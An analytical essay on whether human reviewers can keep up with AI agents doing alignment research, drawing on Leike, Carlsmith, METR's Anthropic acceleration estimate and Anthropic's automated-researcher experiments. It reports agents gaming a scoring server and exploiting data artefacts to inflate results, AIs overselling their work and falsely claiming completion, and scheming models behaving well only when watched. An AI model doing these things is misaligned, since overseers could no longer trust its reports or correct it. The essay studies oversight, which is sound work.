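# Whether human evaluators can keep pace with AI-driven alignment research

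## What human reviewers of automated alignment research have to do

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and to find out when a system does not. Most of the daily work resembles other machine-learning research. Researchers train or modify a model, test its behaviour, read transcripts of what it did, and try to infer how it will act in untested situations. One team might train a model on insecure computer code and find that it then misbehaves in unrelated conversations. Another might trace the internal steps by which a model produces a false account of its own reasoning. A smaller share of the work is theoretical and deals with questions such as what kinds of training could produce a deceptive system, or what evidence would justify releasing a system more capable than any before it.

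AI systems now do a growing part of alignment research, and a leading proposal for making very powerful AI safe is to let them do nearly all of it. Human researchers would then spend most of their time reviewing that work. Whether they can keep up depends partly on how good the AI is and partly on what reviewers have to do.

### The plan to automate alignment research

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that people may be unable to solve the whole alignment problem and do not have to. They only need to build a system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many more things at once. Leike asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of 1,000,000.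 People would then have to pick out the good ones. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team to carry out this plan. According to the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), the team aimed to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how a programme of automated alignment research would unfold. At first, AI agents write code, run experiments and search models for bad behaviour, while people choose the targets and decide what the results mean. Later, the agents invent their own lines of research and measures of success, and begin to write the overall safety assessment, which is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely a new model is to be dangerously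 misaligned. By then the human researchers resemble a funding body reading reports from its grant holders. Each generation of agents helps to vouch for the next, and the paper argues that this chain can produce convincing but wrong assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. The early stage of this automation has already begun. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had come to write almost all of the research code during 2025, could run standard experiments mostly by itself, and did most of the transcript reading.

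How much people will still have to do once AI systems can carry out alignment research is partly a matter of choice. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith 2025) distinguishes two milestones. The first is when AI systems safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. The second, called hand-off, is when people no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the work is safe or good. A laboratory could reach the first and put off the second for a long time. Carlsmith thinks human supervision would not have to slow the research down, because people could evaluate the work as it came out and step in only when they found a problem.

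### Judging the work and taking it back

Reviewers have to judge results, and they also have to be able to resume the research themselves if the AI proves untrustworthy. The second task is harder than it sounds. Below, "takeover" refers to people taking work back from AI systems, not to the more familiar fear of an AI seizing power.

Judging a result and continuing the research require different knowledge. A reviewer can confirm that a new training method made a model lie less often on a held-out test without knowing why the agents tried that method or which others they tried and dropped. Someone who wants to continue the project needs to know both. So two quantities matter. Review coverage is the share of AI-produced work that a person has examined well enough to judge. Catch-up lag is the time people would need, if AI research stopped, to understand it well enough to continue it. A laboratory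 could have good coverage, with somebody signing off each result, and still have a long catch-up lag because nobody understands the project as a whole.

People can fall behind when agents produce more than anyone has time to read. Bowkis and colleagues also expect reviewers to miss more mistakes when they are under pressure to clear a large backlog. The work may also become too hard to follow, since more capable agents can design more elaborate experiments, and their arguments may come to depend on concepts that people do not have. This difficulty depends on the capability gap, meaning how much more able the AI is than the person or weaker AI judging it. Finally, people may lose track of the current state of the research, even if each document would be readable to someone who had read the earlier ones.

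An agent's time horizon affects all of the reviewers' work. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. An agent that can finish a week-long project gives reviewers a week's worth of decisions to check at once.

Human reviewers can fall behind AI agents even if they remain as skilled as ever. Loss of skill is a separate problem, in which researchers who have stopped running experiments forget how to run them, and practice is at least an obvious remedy. Suppose that ten researchers can each check four reports a week properly and their agents write forty, so every report gets checked. Then the agents improve and write 400 a week for the next twelve weeks. The researchers can check only a tenth of the new reports, and by the end 4,320 are unread. They can still check a report from before the change as well as they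 ever did. A report from the twelfth week is harder to check, because it may rely on a measure of honesty that an agent devised in the fifth week, in a report nobody read, and that another agent revised in the eighth without announcing it.

If the agents now prove untrustworthy and the team switches them off, reading the whole backlog at the old pace will take 108 weeks. Perhaps only a tenth of it matters, and reading that much would take about eleven weeks. But the team would need to know which tenth, and it could no longer trust the agents to identify it.

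### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

The case that human reviewers can keep pace rests largely on the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. This is clearly true of some tasks. Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but a moment to check. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) makes the fullest case for extending the principle to alignment research. Its examples include the conjecture that P does not equal NP, which most computer scientists believe and which implies that a large class of mathematical problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Sports spectators can also tell who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can assess their staff in far less time than the staff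 spend working.

His closest comparison is with academic papers. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, and four reviewers together spend about twelve hours on it. Yet when separate committees considered the same submissions, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them, and 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highest.

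The first of those figures is weaker evidence than it looks. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would agree on more than 60% of them. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, since they may share a blind spot. If reviewing takes about an eightieth of the labour of writing, as in the example, a team that only reviewed could keep up with agents producing about eighty times what the team could write. If the agents produced more than that, the team would review a smaller share of their work, even if the principle is true.

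Leike's stronger argument is that if people cannot recognise good alignment research, then research done entirely by people is in trouble too, because whoever found a solution would be unable to convince anybody else to use it. Carlsmith replies that people judging a colleague's work usually also have good reason to think that the colleague was trying to get it right. With an AI, that evidence may be missing, and reviewers then have to rely more on the paper itself.

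The principle has exceptions, several of which Leike listed himself. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Deliberate trickery makes checking much harder. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will pass the code. If running a program before checking it is too risky, writing a new one may be less work than finding what is wrong with the old one. The computer-science argument also has a selection effect, because the problems it covers are by definition ones with checkable solutions. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will. A reviewer can reject any program that does not obviously stop and ask for a plainer one, but this works only if the programs that seem obviously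 to stop really do.

The main dispute is whether this will stay true. A reader commenting on Leike's 2022 post objects that selecting for ideas that look promising to a human reviewer also selects for ideas that fool the reviewer. This can happen without any ill intent, given enough candidates and enough selection. Present systems show signs of something similar. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check, where a reviewer most needs an honest account.

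Some of the disagreement is about how easy it is to verify solutions of any kind. John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, attributes much of the difference between his outlook and that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this question. If verification is easy, delegation works nearly everywhere, but Wentworth suspects that even his keyboard, refrigerator and water bottle have flaws their buyers never noticed. A defender of delegation can reply that such flaws hardly matter unless the buyers could have made better products themselves. That seems right for a refrigerator but is less convincing for a safety assessment, because, as Carlsmith notes, a flawed argument that a dangerous model is safe may allow no second try, whereas a failed training run can be repeated. Reviewers of alignment research need to catch the errors that matter, and checking can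 be easier than producing the research without being reliable enough for that.

### Which kinds of work people can evaluate

Carlsmith's essay distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a person can read it and try to follow the physics, which is output-focused, or look into the authors' reputations and the book's peer review, which is process-focused. Most real judgements mix the two. For example, a manager's code review may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but not bugs that an employee has hidden on purpose, and that is fine if the manager has separate grounds for trusting the employee.

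Process-focused evidence about an AI comes from studying its behaviour and examining its internal workings. Researchers who can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty, but not the third, can train a model on the first level and test whether it works honestly on the second. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on the third. However, this evidence is only as good as the model's candour, because a scheming model, one that deliberately works against its overseers, could behave well wherever it expected them to check.

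Carlsmith also sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They can test empirical research with experiments and check formal research with proofs, but they can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing. He is fairly optimistic about the first two, because people have a good record of reaching agreement and making progress in the natural sciences and mathematics. He sees much of alignment research as ordinary empirical science, with some advantages over biology or neuroscience, because experimenters can inspect and alter every part of a model and run their experiments at the speed of computers. He worries far more about conceptual research, because its typical fields are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements go on for generations.

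Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can test it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could check, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. Theories of how a future AI might deceive its makers do count, until someone finds a way to test them. Any argument that a new model is safe is also partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many different experimental results into one estimate of risk. Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical work will come first and supply better tools for evaluating conceptual research. This argument addresses how hard the work is to evaluate, not whether people will have time to read all the empirical work or remember how far it has progressed.

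For single tasks, it is often enough to distinguish outcome-gradable tasks from hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. An outcome-gradable task is one whose success a computer can score automatically. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes AARs that each try to repair one known fault in a model, where a benchmark measures whether the repair works and no fallible human has to judge it. A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task has no clear evaluation criteria, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how much an experiment on a model built to misbehave reveals about whether the next real model is scheming. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, since people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define what makes it one.

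Other fields also have fuzzy tasks, but whether the work was good tends to become clear in the end. Charlie Griffin (2026) observes in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that benchmark scores eventually show whether an idea for making AI more capable was a good one. The corresponding test in alignment would require releasing a misaligned superintelligence and observing the result.

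Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise work they could not judge alone, usually by giving them help from AI. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

It is unclear how far such methods reach. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate a new result in string theory, even if the task were finely divided and they heard many AI debates. He thinks physicists might be similarly unable to evaluate superhuman physics, but he expects research at the level of top human experts to be much easier to oversee. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although much of its scalable-oversight research in 2025 had focused on them. He remained hopeful because he expected people to be able to follow the work of a human-level automated researcher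 in their own field. He also thought that much of alignment research could be made measurable, and that matters of taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time.

That fraction may be a poor guide to how much depends on it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even tasks that look gradable involve many small judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situation to put the model in and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. The final score records none of those choices.

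## Measured acceleration at Anthropic and the speed at which reviewers fall behind

How quickly reviewers fall behind depends on how fast the research is moving, and the most detailed public evidence on that comes from a single company. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, use some of its internal records to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That figure measures progress in capabilities, but reviewers have to deal with all the work behind the progress, which has probably grown by much more than a factor of two.

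### METR's estimate

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, headcount, AI usage and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The records covered unreleased models, but METR neither asked to try those models nor tried them.

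Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and METR's account of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark-based part of the argument but have to trust METR on much of the rest.

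The headline estimate is that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the METR team was not unanimous. METR wrote that a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

The public evidence for the estimate is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of a composite score that the research group Epoch AI designed. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, and the slope of a line through the scores over time shows the rate of improvement. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees could start using it. In the main analysis, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

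The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses, such as one that assumes a different distribution of difficulty across the benchmark tasks, give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A slow stretch before October 2025 would also make the later rise look steeper.

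METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. An earlier acceleration apparently came from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of capability had sped up relative to a straight-line trend from 2023 onward. Because a new training method can speed up progress without any AI doing research, the 80% estimate matters a great deal, and it depends heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

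Even so, I would be wrong to treat the doubling as an outlier among informed estimates.

Anthropic's public report in August 2026 put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Outside forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A laboratory that planned its hiring around that forecast would have hired too few reviewers.

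### How much more research a doubling implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the rate at which models improve can require far more than doubling the experiments, code and arguments that reviewers read. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Models improve because developers train them with more compute and because researchers find better algorithms. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. Cotra estimates that they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must have risen by the square of the improvement, a factor of four to nine. Researchers are also using up the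 easy ideas faster, which makes good ones harder to find. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates that labour has risen by a factor of roughly ten, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the term "serial labour acceleration" for a speedup that works as if every researcher could think, read, write and talk faster, ten times as fast if the factor is ten. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person.

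Anthropic's staff gave a similar number. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about that much. The interviews give a better picture of what has changed. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that setting up a single idea once took a day or two, so the team skipped some experiments. With AI, they now test many more. Many of those extra experiments won't produce useful results, but they still add to what a successor has to learn.

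### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. This measures output, and nobody at Anthropic suggests that research is going eight times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tried to work out what the increase does imply. Kwa gives the baseline as 2021 to 2024. Kwa also notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion and some of the assumptions.

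Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding. The simplest standard model in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, multiplies code output by the output of all other work, each raised to a power equal to its share of working time. If code output rises by a factor M and coding took a share β of the time, researchers become M^β times as productive. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

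Kwa finds that the estimated gain in researchers' overall productivity hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of thinking, writing and discussion. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding enormously more productive for them to produce eight times as much code. In one such case, each hour of coding is 23 times as productive, researchers spend 17% of their time coding, and their overall productivity rises by a factor of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so AI need only have made each hour about four times as productive, and overall productivity rises by a factor of about 3.1.

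The exception is a strict bottleneck, where every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought. Suppose each used to take half of a researcher's time. If coding took no time, the researcher could spend all day thinking and run twice as many experiments, which would need twice as much code. Code output could at most double, however fast the AI was. Kwa rules this case out because code output rose eightfold.

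That inference assumes that people write code only when it advances the research. If they don't, thinking could still be a strict bottleneck and most of the new code could be surplus. Kwa takes this possibility seriously and gives examples from METR, such as a chart of how a project's tasks depend on one another and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Some people may also write more code because it has become fun, and AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a rough middle value of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4 and the gain in researchers' productivity to around two. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5.

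Kwa adds that if AI has sped up coding enormously, researchers may no longer have time to read the code, which can then become even more bloated. Part of the eightfold rise could then be a result of weaker review.

The last step is to convert researchers' productivity into the company's overall pace. Kwa borrows a rule from Greenblatt, in which the pace of research and development rises with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. By that rule, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make the whole effort about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a factor of about 3.5, far below Cotra's ten. The two nearly agree about the relation between labour and experiments, since doubling the pace would take a factor of four under Cotra's exponent of 0.5 alone. Cotra's figure is higher because she also accounts for the separate contribution of training compute and for ideas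 becoming harder to find. If the doubling is right and AI caused most of it, the public evidence probably supports a range of 3.5 to 10 for how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working by October 2026.

Holding the task fixed gives a cleaner measure of productivity because surplus code isn't counted. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. The task also has an automatic score, which much alignment research lacks.

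### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

On 20 November METR updated its estimates of AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a skilled person.

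A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can do, not how many it does, so its doubling time is not the growth rate of reviewers' backlogs. But it does affect the size of each task they have to review. If the trend held for another year, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and an early mistake in a task of that length could affect all the work that follows.

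The improvement is uneven, which matters for alignment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also set tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. For now, the agents can produce a great deal of work in areas where somebody else has to judge its quality.

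### Whether alignment research is speeding up as well

None of these measurements covers alignment research specifically. AECI is an index of capabilities, and Anthropic's code figure combines all its engineers. METR planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which would at least have shown how much of the faster research was going into safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The failed attempts to design evaluations are perhaps the closest to direct evidence, since designing evaluations is a large part of alignment work, but those attempts involved models working alone, not researchers using them.

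*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues against assuming that alignment research will speed up along with everything else. It argues that structural barriers hold the research back more than any shortage of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. The paper disputes what it calls the big version of the case for automated alignment research, which holds that a lack of capability limits such research, so its productivity will rise alongside the risks. Some forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months, when AI is very capable but people can still act on the results.

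Simple arithmetic lends this some support, since steps that AI doesn't speed up can limit a project even when they are less than half of the work. Suppose a fifth of an alignment project's time goes to steps that stay at a human pace, such as getting permission to study an unreleased model or persuading a company to change its training methods. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI does everything else instantly, the project goes only five times as fast.

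Anthropic's capabilities researchers also work inside an institution, with managers, meetings and limited compute, yet their work seems to have sped up. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly argues that a doubling driven mostly by extra labour rules out the strongest claims that experiments would hold back progress, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. The paper therefore needs to explain why institutions would slow alignment research more than capabilities research. One plausible reason is that a capabilities team can point to a benchmark score, and the company does not need to agree on much else before using the result. A safety argument has no such score, and several people with different views and incentives may have to accept it before anything changes. This makes the paper's thesis more convincing for fuzzy tasks than for outcome-gradable ones,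 because an agent that repairs a measured fault in a model can probably get its repair adopted quickly.

A company could also choose to remove some of the barriers, for example by reserving compute for alignment research or giving outside reviewers earlier access. These steps would build institutional capacity, so they would not refute the paper, but they would make the barriers less permanent than the word "structural" suggests.

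Even if the thesis is correct, it gives reviewers little reassurance. Institutions limit how much research people can use, but they may not limit how much agents produce. A laboratory could run ten times as many alignment experiments without making decisions any faster. Unread experiments would pile up, and the shortage of people able to judge them would itself be one of the structural barriers.

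### How quickly review coverage falls

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose people review all AI output at the start, and that output then doubles every four months while the number of reviewers and the review time per item stay the same. After four months they could review half of the new work, after eight months a quarter, and after a year an eighth. Over the whole year they would review about 30% of the output.

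Doubling the reviewers' speed with new tools, or doubling their number, would raise coverage at the end of the year from an eighth to a quarter. Either change would delay the decline in coverage by only four months, because output doubles in that time. To keep coverage constant, reviewers would have to double their speed every four months for as long as output kept doubling at that rate.

The assumed growth rate is consistent with the code figures, but so is a wide range of other rates. Kwa puts code per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. It doubled about every 3.6 months over the whole period, but the increase between the last two quarters implies a doubling time of about 6.5 months. At that slower rate, coverage after a year would be a little over a quarter without any help from tools.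 The calculation also uses code as a stand-in for research output in general.

A more important weakness is that the illustration treats every item alike. One version of Kwa's model separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumes that AI speeds up the low-stakes kind much more. Under this model, if low-stakes code used to take 70% of coding time, an eightfold rise in total output would consist of nearly ten times as much low-stakes code and about four times as much high-stakes code. High-stakes code would make up about 15% of the total. Reviewers who could once read everything could still read more than four-fifths of the high-stakes code if they ignored all the low-stakes code.

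Sorting work by its stakes could help more than doubling the reviewers' speed. But someone has to know in advance which work is high-stakes, and in alignment research that is often unclear. A small change in how an agent measures honesty may look routine and still alter what every later result means. If the agents do the sorting, reviewers depend on them for judgement that the reviewers should supply themselves.

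### How long it would take to catch up

As a second illustration, suppose that AI agents take over the research and run it at s times the old human pace for m months. They produce as much research as the human team would have produced in sm months. If the team can absorb research k times as fast as it could have produced it, absorbing everything takes sm/k months. If people read continuously while the agents work, they have already used m of those months when the research stops, so the catch-up lag is sm/k − m. If k is at least s, they keep up and the lag is zero.

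Cotra roughly estimates that s = 10 for researchers at Anthropic. If k = 5 and m = 6, the agents produce 60 months' worth of research, which the team needs 12 months to absorb. Six of those months have already passed, so the lag is six months. It grows by a month for each further month the agents work, and would reach twelve months after a year. If the critical period for alignment lasts six to twelve months, people reading at this rate would not finish understanding its results until six to twelve months after it ended.

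The outcome is very sensitive to both s and k. The table gives the lag after six months of AI research, using the lower and upper ends of the range for Anthropic's researchers. Applying that range to alignment research is a further assumption.

| How much faster people absorb research than produce it (k) | Lag if s = 3.5 | Lag if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 6 months |
| 3 | 1 month | 14 months |
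| 2 | 4.5 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 15 months | 54 months |

With s = 3.5 and k = 5, human researchers keep up easily. Anyone who accepts Kwa's figures and thinks research is much easier to understand than to produce can reasonably be relaxed about catch-up lag, at least at the present pace.

k is a guess, and there are reasons to doubt that it is large. The NeurIPS reviewers needed only about an eightieth of the authors' time, but they had to decide whether to accept a paper, not continue the work. Students can learn in a few years what took a field decades, but they learn it from textbooks, after other people have thrown out the mistakes and found simpler explanations. Research that agents finished last month has no textbook yet. Dividing the reading among the team helps less than it seems to, because somebody still has to understand how the parts fit together.

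As the research becomes harder, k falls. Suppose k is 5 for the first month's work and drops by half a point each month, reaching 2.5 for the sixth month's, while s stays at 10. The team then needs two months to absorb the first month's research and four to absorb the sixth month's, and the lag comes to almost eleven months instead of six. When the agents stop, the team is still reading the third month's research, and the remaining work is harder than what it has finished.

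The calculation also assumes that people read at the same speed before and after the agents stop. They may have managed k = 5 only because AI systems summarised the results and answered their questions. If the agents are stopped because nobody trusts those systems any more, the readers lose that help too. In the original example, half of the research is still unread at that point. If k then drops to 2, reading the rest takes 15 months instead of six, and the team may also want to recheck the half that it learned from the AI's summaries.

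## Claude agents doing alignment research at Anthropic

None of the measurements of Anthropic's acceleration covered alignment research separately, but in 2026 the company published two experiments in which a team of Claude agents spent days on an alignment problem with very little direction, while a computer scored every attempt. Because a computer can grade the outcomes, tasks like these should leave human reviewers with less to do than any other kind of alignment research, but people still had plenty to check.

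### A weak teacher and a strong student

The earlier experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April 2026, concerned weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train an AI system that is better than they are at the task. Some of their feedback would be wrong, and a system that learned from it faithfully would learn the errors too. Researchers study this problem with two existing models. A weak model stands in for the people and labels examples, some incorrectly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. A good training method gets the strong model to use what it already knows, so that it ends up more accurate than the weak one.

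The teacher was a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the student was another Qwen model about eight times as large. In the main task, they had to say which of two chatbot replies was better. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much the student gains. Let W be the teacher's accuracy on a held-out test, S the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and C the accuracy that the same student reaches when it learns from correct labels. Then

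PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if the teacher had made no mistakes. If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 65% right has a PGR of 0.25, and one that gets 79.4% right has a PGR of 0.97.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing results with the others, and access to a server that scored its attempts. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction. Without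 these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost triple the human score, still well short of 0.97. The agents also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of research steps.

The comparison favored the agents. The two authors were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and spend far more hours on them. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to the test that produced the final figure of 0.97. This let them fit their methods to that test, so the figure probably overstates how well the best method works elsewhere.

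### What people had to check after the score reached 0.97

Wen and colleagues applied the two best methods to new tasks, in which the student had to judge whether answers to maths problems and pieces of code were correct. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. The researchers traced the failure to the method's reliance on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much worse for code than for maths.

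Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's opinions too crudely and that a better attempt might succeed. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the best one wasn't tested. In any case, a high PGR was a poor guide to whether the method was worth using. Finding that out took separate engineering work and then a diagnosis of what had gone wrong, both of which are much slower than reading a score.

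The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data, and others exploited the scoring process. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions suppressed the shortcuts only when the limit was as low as about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

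Researchers normally catch this kind of trick by testing a method on data from a different source. That check failed on the maths and code tasks because the other data contained the same accidental patterns. A reviewer who looked only at scores, even on unfamiliar data, would have accepted some methods that did not use the teacher. Anthropic reports that its researchers found and disqualified such entries and concludes that people need to inspect both the results of automated research and its methods.

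Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them. This is the clearest first-hand evidence from alignment research that evaluating is easier than producing. However, they give no timings, and they were experts checking solutions to a problem they had set up themselves. They also had to understand only the solutions that mattered, which is less than they would need to understand if AI took over alignment research.

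The work was still understandable. A specialist can easily follow even the example of an "alien" idea, though a person might not have thought of it. The method checks whether the weak teacher gave the same label to training examples whose internal representations in the strong model are similar. It combines this check with a few related measures, keeps the best-scoring half of the examples, and trains on those.

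The paper argues that this is unlikely to last. It predicts that if developers reward agents only for results, ideas that are hard to verify will eventually appear, and science will become a matter of raising a score without understanding why it rises. The paper suggests legibility training, which would reward agents for work that people can follow as well as for work that succeeds. The experiment did not test this. Readers might reward clear explanations that are wrong, so somebody would have to compare each explanation with what the agent did.

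The experiment also gives a reason to distrust experts' opinions of untested research ideas. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and in development runs, many ideas that sounded principled did not work. If the researchers had picked the best ideas by judgement, as in Leike's original plan, they would have discarded some of the good ones. Choosing by score worked better, provided that somebody then checked how the top-scoring ideas had achieved their scores.

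### Repairing ten known faults

The second experiment, from August 2026, had better safeguards. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults that other researchers already knew how to measure. These included sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief; deception, where it asserts under pressure what it otherwise treats as false; and prompt injection, where it obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading.

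Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, and use it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent shared it with the others. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

Each fault had between three and five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

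closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

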